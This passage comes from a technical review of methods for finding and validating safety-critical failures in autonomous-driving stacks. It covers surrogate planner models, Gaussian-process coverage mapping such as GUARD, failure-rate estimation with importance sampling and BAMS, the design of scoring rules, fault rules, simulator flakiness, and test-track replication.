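f(x) = s(π(x), x)

where π(x) is the stack's plan and s is the scoring rule the tester wrote. Only π is unknown. With half-second steps, only about 8 of AdvSim's 28 parameters directly affect what the stack sees before it plans, so a model of the plan would have a smaller problem to solve than a model of the score. Each query would also provide a whole planned path to learn from instead of one number.

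In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) modeled SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two planners that drive from camera images. Testing such a planner on an altered scene requires new video from six cameras, and generating a 5.4-second clip took about 1.4 GPU-hours. At that rate, AdvSim's 75 queries would take 105 GPU-hours per scene.

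To avoid rendering during the search, they copied the part of each planner that turns its internal description of the scene into a plan, and kept its weights fixed. A small new network, the adapter, produces that internal description from the true positions of road users and the map. They trained the adapter to match the internal descriptions and plans recorded from the real planner on nuScenes, a public set of labeled drives. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, compared with 86 million and 92 million for the full planners.

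This requires much more than black-box access, because the tester needs the weights of the planning part, recordings of the network's internal values, and driving data labeled with everyone's true position. The researchers used the copy's gradients to adjust an attacking vehicle's acceleration and steering at every time step. A tester without this access could train a model on the stack's inputs and plans alone, but that model would have to learn the planning part from scratch.

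Seyam and colleagues checked the copies on 5,119 ordinary driving samples. SparseDrive planned a collision in about 82 of them. Its copy predicted 78 collisions, and 47 of those predictions were correct, a precision of 0.60. The copy missed 43% of the real collisions. DiffusionDrive's copy had a precision of 0.67 and missed 46%. About 1.5% of all samples involved a collision, so a sample in which a copy predicted one was 38 to 51 times as likely to involve a collision as a randomly chosen sample.

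A search can drift towards scenarios where the copy is wrong and the real planner would be safe, so these figures do not show how accurate the copies are during a search. The real planners' behaviour in the finished attack scenes is a better check. SparseDrive hit the attacking vehicle in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50, so the intended collision did not happen in 36% and 48% of the scenes, respectively.

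The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and rendering the 50 final scenes took another 70. Excluding adapter training, that is 3.1 GPU-hours per confirmed collision for SparseDrive and 3.8 for DiffusionDrive. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a search without gradients would need about 4,300 GPU-hours to render every candidate for the real planner. They did not run that search, and almost all of the estimated time is for generating video. AdvSim's queries, which edited lidar data, took about three seconds each, so a copy of the planner would have saved far less time there.

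The copy also assumes that perception works. That was reasonable for these two planners, which detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions in a separate closed-loop test. But the copy could miss failures like AdvSim's collision with a pedestrian hidden by a bus, because it would be given the pedestrian's position and might plan a safe path.

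## Can it find many different failures or say how often the vehicle fails?

Bayesian optimization can help find different failures and estimate how often the vehicle fails, but not if it only looks for the worst scenario. Such a search tends to return to failures it has already found. It also favors dangerous scenarios, so its simulations fail much more often than the vehicle would in ordinary traffic. To map the failures, the search has to test scenarios near the boundary between passing and failing. To estimate how often the vehicle fails, the tester also has to know how common each scenario is on the road.

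### Worst case, coverage and failure rate

The worst scenario found is the easiest result to defend, because the stack did collide in the simulation, whatever the surrogate predicted. The further claim that no worse scenario exists relies on the surrogate for every scenario the search did not simulate. Huang, Sun and Tian proposed a method for finding the worst scenario in 2024, which Wu and colleagues place among searches that learn only from each scenario's risk score.

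Coverage means knowing which scenarios the vehicle passes and which it fails across the full range the tester allows. Engineers need it to decide where a vehicle may operate or to see what a new release has broken. The failure rate is the probability that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn from ordinary traffic.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) adds the goal of finding the most likely failure. A moderate collision after an everyday cut-in may be more urgent to fix than a severe one that happens only at a gap drivers almost never leave. Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure rate also serves the other goals, because it produces a set of failures and the likelihood of each.

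### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

Suppose cut-ins come in two kinds, and a search has run 100 simulations:

| | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cut-ins in traffic | 1% | 99% |
| Chance that the stack fails | 40% | 0.1% |
| Share of the search's simulations | 80% | 20% |

Suppose 1% of driving scenarios have a short gap, and the vehicle fails in 40% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The true failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.5%. But a search that spends 80 of its 100 simulations on short gaps would typically find 32 failures there, which is 32% of all its simulations.

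Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each result. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in traffic and q(x) is the probability that the tester draws it, the estimated rate from n simulations is

(1/n) Σᵢ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Each short-gap failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.80 = 0.0125, so 32 of them give an estimate of 0.4%. Each long-gap failure gets a weight of 0.99/0.20 = 4.95. About one search in 50 would find such a failure, and its estimate would jump to more than 5%. The estimates average out to the true rate, but most individual searches come out slightly low and a few come out far too high.

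The correction works only if the tester draws scenarios at random with known probabilities and every scenario in which the vehicle could fail has some chance of being drawn. Ordinary Bayesian optimization simulates whichever scenario has the highest acquisition value, so its queries have no usable sampling density q(x). To get a failure rate, the tester must either add a stage of random draws or calculate the rate from the surrogate.

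### Mapping the boundary between passing and failing

A GP can give every untested scenario a probability of failing. If the score is the closest distance to another road user, and anything below a threshold γ counts as a failure, that probability is

P(failure at x) = Φ((γ − μ(x)) / σ(x))

The tester can then divide the search space into scenarios that probably pass, scenarios that probably fail, and scenarios the model cannot classify with enough confidence.

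The most useful queries are those that could fall on either side of the threshold. An acquisition function called straddle finds them by maximizing

βσ(x) − |μ(x) − γ|

where β sets the weight on uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 1 metre and β is 0.5. The GP predicts a closest distance of 0.1 metres for one scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 1.1 metres for another, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A worst-case search would choose the first. Straddle values it at −0.8 and the second at 0.1, so it chooses the second. The first is almost certainly a failure, and simulating it would barely change the map.

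Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, used simulations they had chosen in advance to estimate the boundary between collision and no collision. In each simulation, an automated vehicle drove round a bend towards the slow-moving back of a traffic jam. They varied its speed, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam and the width of the radar's field of view, then trained a GP to predict whether the two vehicles would collide.

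With 90 training simulations, the model correctly classified all ten test scenarios in one dataset and nine of ten in another. Ten scenarios are too few to establish accuracy, since a model that misclassified a quarter of all scenarios would still classify all ten correctly about 6% of the time. The boundaries from the two datasets also differed by up to 4.5, on a scale that mixes kilometres per hour with degrees. With datasets of 1,000 simulations, the largest difference fell to 1.25.

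The boundary helps diagnose failures. In one pair of simulations with almost the same speeds, the vehicle collided when its radar covered 11.4 degrees and stopped in time when it covered 13.3 degrees. The predictions became less certain near the limits of the parameter ranges, where fewer simulations were nearby.

### GUARD

In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023) use the GP to choose which simulations to run. Their method, GUARD, models the vehicle's closest distance to other road users and uses straddle to refine the boundary between passing and failing. A pass meant staying at least 1 metre away. They tested the planner from PLT, one of the four stacks in the AdvSim study, in closed loop. The ten scenario types included cut-ins, a braking vehicle ahead, lane changes and merges from ramps, each with five parameters.

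GUARD ran 1,000 tests for each scenario type. It spread the first 200 across the search space and used straddle to choose the rest. It classified a scenario as a pass or a failure if the GP gave that outcome a probability of at least 70%, and otherwise labeled it unknown.

All the baselines divide the parameters into ranges. The grid used four values per parameter and treated every scenario in a cell as having the same outcome. Two-way testing covers every combination of values for each pair of parameters, and three-way testing does the same for each triple. HiddenGems searches for cells near the boundary. Conformal inference divides the space into regions of different sizes and classifies each region from samples taken in it.

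| Method | Space classified | Balanced accuracy | Failing scenarios identified | Predicted passes that actually fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 94.3% | 84.2% | 58.9% | 5.9% |
| Grid | 87.7% | 62.3% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Two-way testing | 92.2% | 60.3% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Three-way testing | 92.4% | 59.7% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| HiddenGems | 72.8% | 66.2% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 61.8% | 16.6% | 23.8% |

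(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on passing scenarios and the accuracy on failing ones, among those the method classified.)

GUARD was clearly the best of these methods, but its map doesn't guarantee safety. It missed 41% of the failing scenarios, and about one in 17 of the scenarios it marked as passes would fail. A tester can require more than 70% confidence, but that leaves more of the space unknown.

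Almost all of the map is predicted. With five parameters, 1,000 tests are equivalent to a grid with about four values of each, and GUARD relies on the GP for everything in between. Changing only the kernel can therefore change the result considerably. The standard version multiplies together five Matérn kernels, one for each parameter. When a single squared exponential kernel for all five was used instead, the share of predicted passes that actually fail rose from 5.9% to 10.6%. Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, complain that vehicle testers usually accept such predictions without checking them.

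Tu and colleagues did check theirs, using a fine grid of simulations and interpolating linearly between the points. The interpolation smooths out any jump narrower than the grid spacing, so the interpolated results may have been slightly easier for a GP to fit than the real simulator's.

The choice of tests seems to have mattered less than the GP itself. When Tu and colleagues replaced straddle with acquisition functions that search for the worst case, GUARD still identified 49% to 52% of the failing scenarios, about twice as many as the grid. They suggest that the failing regions were so small that even the most severe failures lay close to a boundary. They did not fit the same GP to randomly chosen tests, so it is unclear how much any of these acquisition functions helped.

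The method can also compare software versions. GUARD classified 18.5% of the search space as failing for the original planner and 24.0% for a more aggressive one. It located the scenarios that only the aggressive planner failed, including a lane change beside merging traffic that ended in a collision. These percentages are not failure rates on the road, because the testers defined the search space and rare and common situations count equally in it.

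### When are two failures different?

Many failures may come from a single fault. Wu and colleagues tested a driving system with a car cutting in from the next lane, varying the initial gap, the car's speed and how long it took to change lanes. Their search found one connected region of dangerous scenarios. They compared the two scenarios furthest apart in that region, which began with gaps of 31 and 49 metres. In both, the system started braking only when the other car had nearly finished its lane change.

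Wu and colleagues conclude that an engineer needs to analyze only one scenario from each region. That would save a lot of work, but two scenarios from one region are weak evidence for a general rule. A region could contain a late reaction at one end and a missed detection at the other.

Two features help their search explore and avoid repeating itself. It favors parts of the space with few simulations, and it gives less weight to each result in a crowded area, so a cluster of similar failures does not make that area look more promising. The new version adds a bonus for areas that contain both safe and dangerous scenarios. The bonus raised a measure of how accurately the search located the dangerous region from 0.78 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect, with almost no change in how well it predicted individual outcomes.

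The cut-in search used 2,750 simulations, about as many as a grid with 14 values per parameter. Random sampling predicted the outcomes reasonably well in this test, scoring 0.86 against 0.95 for the search. The gap was much larger on an artificial four-parameter function with four separate peaks, where random sampling scored 0.03 and the search 0.96. Only about 0.004% of that function's space counted as dangerous, so a tester would expect to hit a dangerous point about once in 30,000 random samples. The peaks were smooth, however, which makes them easier to find than a failure that appears abruptly.

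Another way to avoid repetition is to exclude a failing region once the search has found its edges, as Gangopadhyay and colleagues did in their pedestrian tests. This depends on the surrogate being right about the region, because the search will miss any different failure inside it.

### Estimating the rate from the surrogate or from simulations

Moss and colleagues calculate the failure rate by applying importance sampling to the surrogate, which takes almost no computing time. They fit a GP and convert its output into a probability of failure, so the method works for systems that return only pass or fail. Three acquisition functions choose the simulations: one explores uncertain areas, one refines the predicted failure boundary, and one samples from the region where the GP predicts failures. All three account for how likely each scenario is in operation.

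Moss and colleagues applied this to a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, with the approach angle and the distance to the runway as parameters. The method depends entirely on the surrogate's predictions, so if the GP predicts a pass where the system fails, the estimated rate omits that failure, and drawing more samples from the GP won't correct it. With two parameters, a tester can at least check the predictions at closely spaced points.

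In *Accelerated Training for Connected and Automated Vehicles Based on Adaptive Evaluation Method*, a report funded by the US Department of Transportation, Liu and Feng (2020) use the surrogate only to decide what to test, and they estimate the failure rate from the test results. In their example, a car cuts in ahead of the vehicle under test, and each cut-in is described by the gap and the speed difference at that moment. They took the frequency of each combination from 414,770 cut-ins recorded in Michigan.

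Liu and Feng use a standard car-following model as a rough guess at how the vehicle will behave, and fit GPs to the differences between that guess and the vehicle's results. Because these differences change abruptly between scenarios, they first sort the scenarios by whether the guess seems accurate, then fit a separate GP to each group.

After 50 initial tests and 50 chosen adaptively, the method needed only 21 more to estimate the accident rate to within 20%, for a total of 121. Relying on the car-following model alone took 2,090 tests, and drawing scenarios at their natural frequency took 190,000, about 1,570 times as many as the method used. But the example had only 3,420 possible scenarios. If each one always gives the same result, a tester could calculate the exact rate by running them all once, which would take only about 28 times as many tests as the method.

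Liu and Feng reserve a small share of the random draws for scenarios that neither the car-following model nor the GP predicts to be dangerous. This keeps the estimate correct on average even if both models are wrong. But with the 10% share they mention, only about two of the last 21 tests would use such scenarios. If the vehicle passes both, the estimate omits any failure that both models missed, and the 20% margin does not reflect it. The initial tests offer some extra protection, because about half of them used scenarios not marked as critical.

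### BAMS on recorded driving

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, applied a similar idea at Waymo to much more varied traffic. Their method, BAMS, selects from 44,911 driving recordings instead of perturbing trajectories. A neural network uses 512 numbers to summarize the road layout, the other road users and the vehicle's motion at the start of each recording. A second network reduces these to 12 numbers, which the GP takes as input.

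For each recording, a planner had generated 32 possible continuations. The score was based on time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if they kept moving as they were. Sinha and colleagues took the shortest time to collision in each continuation and used the 25th percentile of those 32 values. They set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings, about 449, counted as near-accidents.

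BAMS chooses simulations that should reduce the GP's uncertainty across the whole collection of recordings. It measures the uncertainty about each recording as p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the recording contains a near-accident. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. BAMS estimates how much each possible simulation would reduce the average of p(1 − p) over all the recordings. It therefore favors uncertain recordings that resemble many others, since one result then informs the predictions for all of them. It can also use a noisier score, based on only five continuations, that takes less computation.

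This stage uses the equivalent of 50 full simulations. BAMS then samples about 2,246 recordings with probability proportional to p²·⁵, simulates them fully, and weights the results to estimate the rate.

| Method | Near-accidents found | Standard error, relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 51.1% | 9% |
| BAMS with full simulations only | 38.8% | 10% |
| Same GP, random training recordings, both scores | 46.0% | 12% |
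| Same GP, random training recordings, full simulations only | 36.8% | 24% |
| Cross-entropy method | 9.6% | 21% |
| Importance sampling by predicted difficulty | 5.1% | 23% |
| Monte Carlo | 4.8% | 37% |

Sinha and colleagues report that BAMS found ten times as many issues as either Monte Carlo or importance sampling based on a model of how difficult each recording is. The variance of its rate estimate was 15 times smaller than with Monte Carlo and 6 times smaller than with importance sampling. Its standard error, which is the square root of the variance, was therefore about 4 and 2.5 times smaller.

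The Monte Carlo estimate has a surprisingly high relative standard error of 37%. If a tester draws 2,246 recordings with equal probability and 1% are near-accidents, the error should be about 21%. The likely reason for the difference is that the study's Monte Carlo method gave each recording a random score and sampled according to those scores, which adds variance for no benefit. Compared with uniform sampling, BAMS would reduce the variance about fivefold, which is still substantial but only a third of the reported gain. Importance sampling by difficulty would be slightly worse than uniform sampling.

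The number of near-accidents found does not have this problem and is reliable. But a GP trained on randomly chosen recordings found 46.0%, so most of the tenfold gain came from the GP and a good 12-number summary. Choosing the training simulations carefully added about five percentage points. It mattered more for estimating the rate when only full simulations were available, cutting the standard error from 24% to 10%.

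A high share of dangerous queries doesn't reliably indicate good coverage. For example, the cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the most dangerous results. By its last batch, it was choosing recordings with much shorter times to collision than random sampling did, but it found only 9.6% of the near-accidents because it had concentrated on a few kinds.

With a fixed number of simulations, a tester also has to trade off finding failures against measuring their rate. Ranking all the recordings by the GP's predictions and simulating the top 2,246 would find about 80% of the near-accidents. BAMS finds 51% because it has to draw recordings at random to keep the rate estimate valid.

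Sinha and colleagues stress that the estimate is unbiased even if the GP is wrong. This is an important advantage over calculating the rate from the surrogate, but it only describes the average over many repetitions. A recording with a predicted probability of 0.5% is 100,000 times less likely to be drawn than one with 50%. If the GP wrongly predicts a very low probability for a group of near-accidents, a single run will almost certainly miss them and report a rate that is too low. Drawing a fixed share of the recordings uniformly, as Liu and Feng do with their scenarios, would limit this risk but find fewer failures.

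### Rates for perturbed trajectories

None of these studies estimated a failure rate over full trajectory perturbations, partly because of a shortage of simulations and partly because the tester also needs p(x), the frequency of each perturbation in traffic. Liu and Feng could estimate p(x) by counting, because their recordings contained an average of 121 cut-ins for each of the 3,420 combinations of gap and speed difference. With AdvSim's 28 parameters (assuming half-second steps), nearly all combinations would have no recorded example. BAMS avoids this problem by using whole recordings and counting each one once, but it can then find only failures that arise from recorded situations.

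A learned traffic model could assign a probability to each perturbed trajectory, but errors in those probabilities would cause errors in the estimated failure rate. In the cut-in example, if the model assumed that short gaps made up 1% of traffic when they actually made up 2%, the estimated failure rate would be 0.5% when the true rate was 0.9%, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

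## What does a collision found this way show?

A collision found this way shows that the stack can fail in that simulator when other road users make those movements. The tester still has to find out whether a competent driver could have avoided the collision, whether it recurs when the test is repeated, and whether a real car would also crash. The score the search optimizes heavily affects which collisions it finds.

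### What the score rewards

Testers often build the score from closest distance, the shortest time to collision (TTC) during the test, or post-encroachment time (PET). TTC assumes that both road users keep their current speed and direction. PET applies when two paths cross, and is the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it. Low values of all three indicate danger.

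The three measurements can rank the same encounters differently. In these examples the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s:

| Encounter | Closest distance | Shortest TTC | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car drives alongside in the next lane at the same speed | 1 m | None | None |
| The ego vehicle starts braking 18 m from a stationary car and stops 3 m behind it | 3 m | 0.9 s | None |
| A car crosses ahead and clears the crossing point 0.4 s before the ego vehicle arrives | About 3 m | None | 0.4 s |

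The harmless first encounter ranks as the worst by closest distance. Time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) avoid this mistake, but each is undefined in many encounters, and a Gaussian process needs a number for every scenario. Using 1/TTC solves the problem for TTC, because it is zero when the two road users are not on course to collide.

A run that ends in a collision can still get an unremarkable score. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) drove a real automated car past a pedestrian dummy 23 times and approximated time to collision (TTC) as distance divided by relative speed. The car hit the dummy in one run, where the shortest TTC was 2.1 seconds. Six runs without a collision had shorter minimum TTCs. The car was creeping forward when it hit the dummy, and dividing by a low speed gives a long TTC.

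A yes/no collision score avoids these problems but gives a GP almost no information until the first failure. With a prior mean of 0, the GP predicts 0 everywhere, so UCB spreads out its queries. Fitting the GP's hyperparameters can make the search worse, because a flat function fits these all-zero scores best and the GP may then predict no failures anywhere with high confidence.

AdvSim caused far fewer collisions with closest distance as its score than with its usual one. Wang and colleagues also tried several other scores on the P3 stack:

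| Score | Scenes with a collision within 5 s |
|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | 8.5% |
| Traffic rules and comfort only | 9.0% |
| Closest distance | 13.5% |
| Distance from the human's route only | 14.8% |
| P3's training loss | 18.3% |
| Collision cost, distance from the human's route, rules and comfort | 29.5% |
| Collision cost only | 30.6% |
| Collision cost and distance from the human's route | 32.0% |

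The training loss penalizes P3 for ranking another path above the one the human drove. Replacing closest distance with the last score in the table raised the collision rate by 18.5 percentage points. Replacing the worst search method with the best raised it by about 14 points, so the choice of score mattered at least as much as the choice of search algorithm.

This happens because the search maximizes the score, whether or not a high score means a collision. Maximizing the score for rules and comfort raised P3's sideways acceleration from 3.09 to 3.52 m/s², more than any other score, but added only about two scenes with a collision. A better search algorithm would have found even harsher maneuvers, but not necessarily more collisions.

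### Could the ego vehicle have avoided it?

Some collisions provide no information about the stack because the other driver caused them. *AdvFuzz* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that generated 1,109 crashes in 240 hours. Manual diagnosis found that other vehicles had caused all of them. *AuthSim* (2025) gives typical examples, such as a car that rear-ends an ego vehicle that has not braked suddenly, or one that deliberately hits the ego vehicle's side.

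AdvSim guards against this by keeping the human driver's recorded route free of collisions, but a sensible driver might not choose that route. Suppose the human drove through an empty junction at a steady speed, and AdvSim sends a car towards the junction on a path that passes just behind the human's car. A stack that kept to the human's route and speed would get through safely, but a cautious one that sees the car coming and brakes would be hit.

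Hanselmann and colleagues checked KING's scenes after the search by having a rule-based expert drive them. The expert has access to every vehicle's true position and can forecast their movements accurately. It found no safe way through about 20% of the scenes with four other vehicles. The search caused a collision in about 80% of scenes, so roughly a quarter of the collisions were in scenes the expert could not drive safely.

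If the expert solves a scene, that is stronger evidence than a recorded route, because it shows that a driver who reacts to the traffic can avoid the collision. But the expert has information that no real driver has, so a scene it can solve may still be unreasonably hard. The expert also makes mistakes, so a better driver might solve some of the scenes it failed. In a separate test, it had a collision on three of 82 ordinary junction routes (3.66%).

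Another weakness is that the other vehicles' paths are fixed once the search ends. A stack that sets off more slowly may avoid a collision by arriving at a different time. Hanselmann and colleagues tested for this by training the AIM-BEV stack further on ordinary traffic, with none of the dangerous scenes. Its collision rate in held-out KING scenes fell from 100% to 57%. Many of the original collisions therefore depended on details of how the stack happened to drive.

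The remaining failures did reveal a more general weakness. When the training also included solvable KING scenes, the collision rate in held-out scenes fell to 29%. On the 82 junction routes, which were not built with KING, it fell from 17.5% to 8.1%, compared with 19.5% after ordinary training alone. KING uses a gradient-based search, but a tester could use the same experiment to check whether failures found by Bayesian optimization are useful.

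### Was the ego vehicle at fault?

A collision can be avoidable without being the ego vehicle's fault. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that a vehicle on a priority road may assume that others will obey their stop signs. Most searches for critical scenarios ignore such assumptions. The paper also describes careless driving that a score based on collisions would miss, in which a vehicle merges into a main road without adjusting its speed and avoids a collision only because the approaching car is far enough away.

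Simple rules can assign fault automatically in many collisions. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the ego vehicle is not at fault if it is standing still, and it is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it. If another vehicle hits it from behind, the ego vehicle is at fault only if it was changing lanes. Under these rules, a stack that stops for no reason in fast traffic and gets rear-ended would not be at fault.

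*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) instead labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before impact, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. At 15 m/s, the required stopping distance is 18.8 metres. The formula allows no reaction time, and half a second would add 7.5 metres. With the same search method, 40% of collisions were labelled avoidable for CARLA's built-in controller and 84% for a learned one, so the share depends on the stack as well as the search.

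Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, wrote more detailed rules for two cars on a highway, based on the safety standard ISO 34502. A collision is invalid if the other car cut in or braked too close to the ego vehicle, or accelerated towards it from behind. All other collisions count as valid failures. When the other car is in front in the same lane, it must have left a gap of at least

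d = (v_ego² − v_other²) / 10 + 0.2 v_ego + 5

when it began its maneuver. The formula assumes that both cars can brake at 5 m/s² and that the ego vehicle reacts in 0.2 seconds, then adds a 5-metre margin. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and the other car cuts in at 20 m/s, the required gap is 32.5 metres. A collision after a cut-in at 40 metres is therefore a valid failure, while one after a cut-in at 25 metres is not. With a more human reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the required gap would be 65 metres and both would be invalid.

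The rules can also discard real failures. As written, they reject a collision if the other car accelerated behind the ego vehicle in the same lane at any time before the crash, even if that car later overtook, left plenty of room and braked gently. Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios they had labeled by hand, so they could have missed such errors.

Dynasto uses the same rules in its score. A valid collision earns a 30-point bonus, and an invalid one incurs a penalty that grows with the shortfall in distance. Reinforcement learning first trains an adversarial driver, and a genetic algorithm then replays that driver's actions from different starting positions and speeds. With 4,000 simulations in a simple two-dimensional simulator, this method found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversarial driver alone. An earlier adversarial driver, rewarded for every collision,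 found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm, while the one rewarded only for valid collisions found more. This suggests that testers should score validity during the search instead of only filtering the results afterward.

### How validity checks affect the search

Dynasto's bonus would make Bayesian optimization harder, because a Gaussian process (GP) handles sudden jumps in score poorly. Two almost identical cut-ins, one that just meets the required gap and one that just misses it, could differ by more than 30 points. A tester could instead fit one GP to the danger and another to the spare distance, which changes smoothly. Multiplying expected improvement in danger by the probability that the spare distance is positive would then favor scenarios that are both dangerous and valid.

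Constraints can also split the search space. Suppose that in the recording, the human driver's car occupies a crossing point from 4.0 to 4.6 seconds, and another car needs 0.5 seconds to cross it. AdvSim's check rules out every path on which that other car arrives between 3.5 and 4.6 seconds. The allowed paths form two groups, one passing in front and one behind. The closest calls are on paths that arrive just before 3.5 seconds or just after 4.6 seconds. A local search that starts in one group may never reach the other, whereas Bayesian optimization can reach both, but it will waste queries on forbidden paths unless it has a way to identify them.

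The allowed space also shrinks quickly as more vehicles move. If one random path in ten is acceptable for a single vehicle, only one combination in 10,000 is acceptable for four, even before checking that the vehicles avoid each other.

KING checks whether a scene is solvable only after the search, so the check doesn't restrict the search space. But a search that stops at its first collision will sometimes return an unsolvable scene, about a quarter of the time if such scenes are as common as in KING's results. To avoid this, the tester has to run the check each time the search finds a collision and continue searching if the scene fails.

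### Does it happen again in simulation?

A tester who finds a collision in an open-loop test first needs to rerun the scene in closed loop, which is practical if only the failures are rerun. AdvSim's search against P3 ran the stack 30,675 times and found collisions in about 131 scenes. Replanning ten times a second for five seconds in each of those scenes would take about 6,550 more runs, plus the extra lidar simulation.

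Even an identical rerun may give a different result. Osikowicz and colleagues chose the MetaDrive simulator partly because earlier work had found no unintended randomness in it. Yet 1.52% of scenarios scored differently on a second run, even though the researchers had fixed the random seeds and restarted the simulator after every scenario. They compared scores to five significant digits, so some of the differences may have been tiny.

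Other simulators may be less consistent. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially inconsistent. Causes included simulator bugs and the rendering engine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives concurrency as another cause, since programs running at the same time can interact in a different order on each run.

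Random variation matters more in a search than in a single test because the search selects the most extreme results, including those that are extreme by chance. Suppose 100 scenarios all have a true closest distance of 2 metres, and the measured distance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The lowest of the 100 measurements will typically be about 0.75 metres. The search would return this run as a near miss, but a rerun would probably give a distance close to 2 metres.

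The GP's noise term corrects for some of this luck. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, a noise-free GP given a score of 2 predicts 2 for that scenario with no uncertainty, so UCB gains nothing by testing it again. With a noise variance of 0.25, the GP predicts 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.45. If a rerun then scores 0.8, the prediction falls to 1.24.

This correction works only if the search can repeat a scenario. Osikowicz and colleagues removed each scenario from the pool after simulating it, so their search could never check whether a result was luck. The usual assumption that noise is equal across scenarios also fails when most scenarios give the same result on every run and a few switch between a pass and a collision.

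A tester should rerun the final scenarios and leave the original result out of the count. If five reruns of a scenario all end in a collision, the tester can be 95% confident that the scenario ends in one at least 55% of the time. A scenario that ends in a collision in only one of five reruns may still reveal a real fault, because the variation can come from the stack. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, but the automated car still took different paths in five identical simulations. They attribute this to the driving software or its connection to the simulator.

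Running the same scenario in another simulator is a harder test. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems left their lane. They counted a failure as valid only if it also occurred in other simulators. Of the failures found, 47% were valid when the search used one simulator and 70% when it ran every road in two simulators and favored roads on which their results agreed. The search used a genetic algorithm, and the roads had no other traffic. Simulators can share an unrealistic simplification, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that a real car would fail.

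### Does it happen on a real road?

The best evidence comes from the test-track study by Fremont and colleagues. They tested Apollo, an open-source autonomy stack, in a Lincoln sedan that turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. Of 1,294 simulations in a detailed copy of the track, about 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres.

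They then chose seven scenarios to run on the track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

If the runs were independent, a difference this large between the unsafe scenarios and the rest would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The simulation helped predict which situations were dangerous, at least for this junction. But only two of the scenarios had failed in simulation, so the 5 out of 8 result is weak evidence of how often simulated failures recur in general.

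Results also varied widely between runs of the same scenario. One of the two unsafe scenarios produced a collision in one run and a closest distance of 6.2 metres in another. The simulator also understated the risk in one scenario, where the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that a simulator that understates risk creates false confidence.

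Judging by the recordings, the planner was at fault in four of the six unsafe track runs, typically because it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, the stack seems to have wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The sixth run, which ended in the collision, was apparently a perception failure, as the stack did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Perception failures may be the hardest to reproduce in simulation. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may still be unsuitable for testing perception, because it gets reflections, materials or lighting wrong.

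*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) describes tests that fall between pure simulation and real driving, including mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with simulated elements. The experiments used a small-scale car indoors and identified conditions under which failures in one kind of test did not recur in another.

No published study appears to have used Bayesian optimization to find failures in simulation and then repeated them on a track or road. Fremont and colleagues drew their scenarios at random. Failures found by Bayesian optimization may recur on a track less often than theirs did, because it seeks out the highest scores and some of those may come from flaws in the simulator. A direct comparison would repeat failures found by random sampling and by Bayesian optimization on the same track. Eight people needed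 half a day to set up the pedestrian test and another half a day for about 25 runs, so even a few repeats of ten scenarios would take more than a day.
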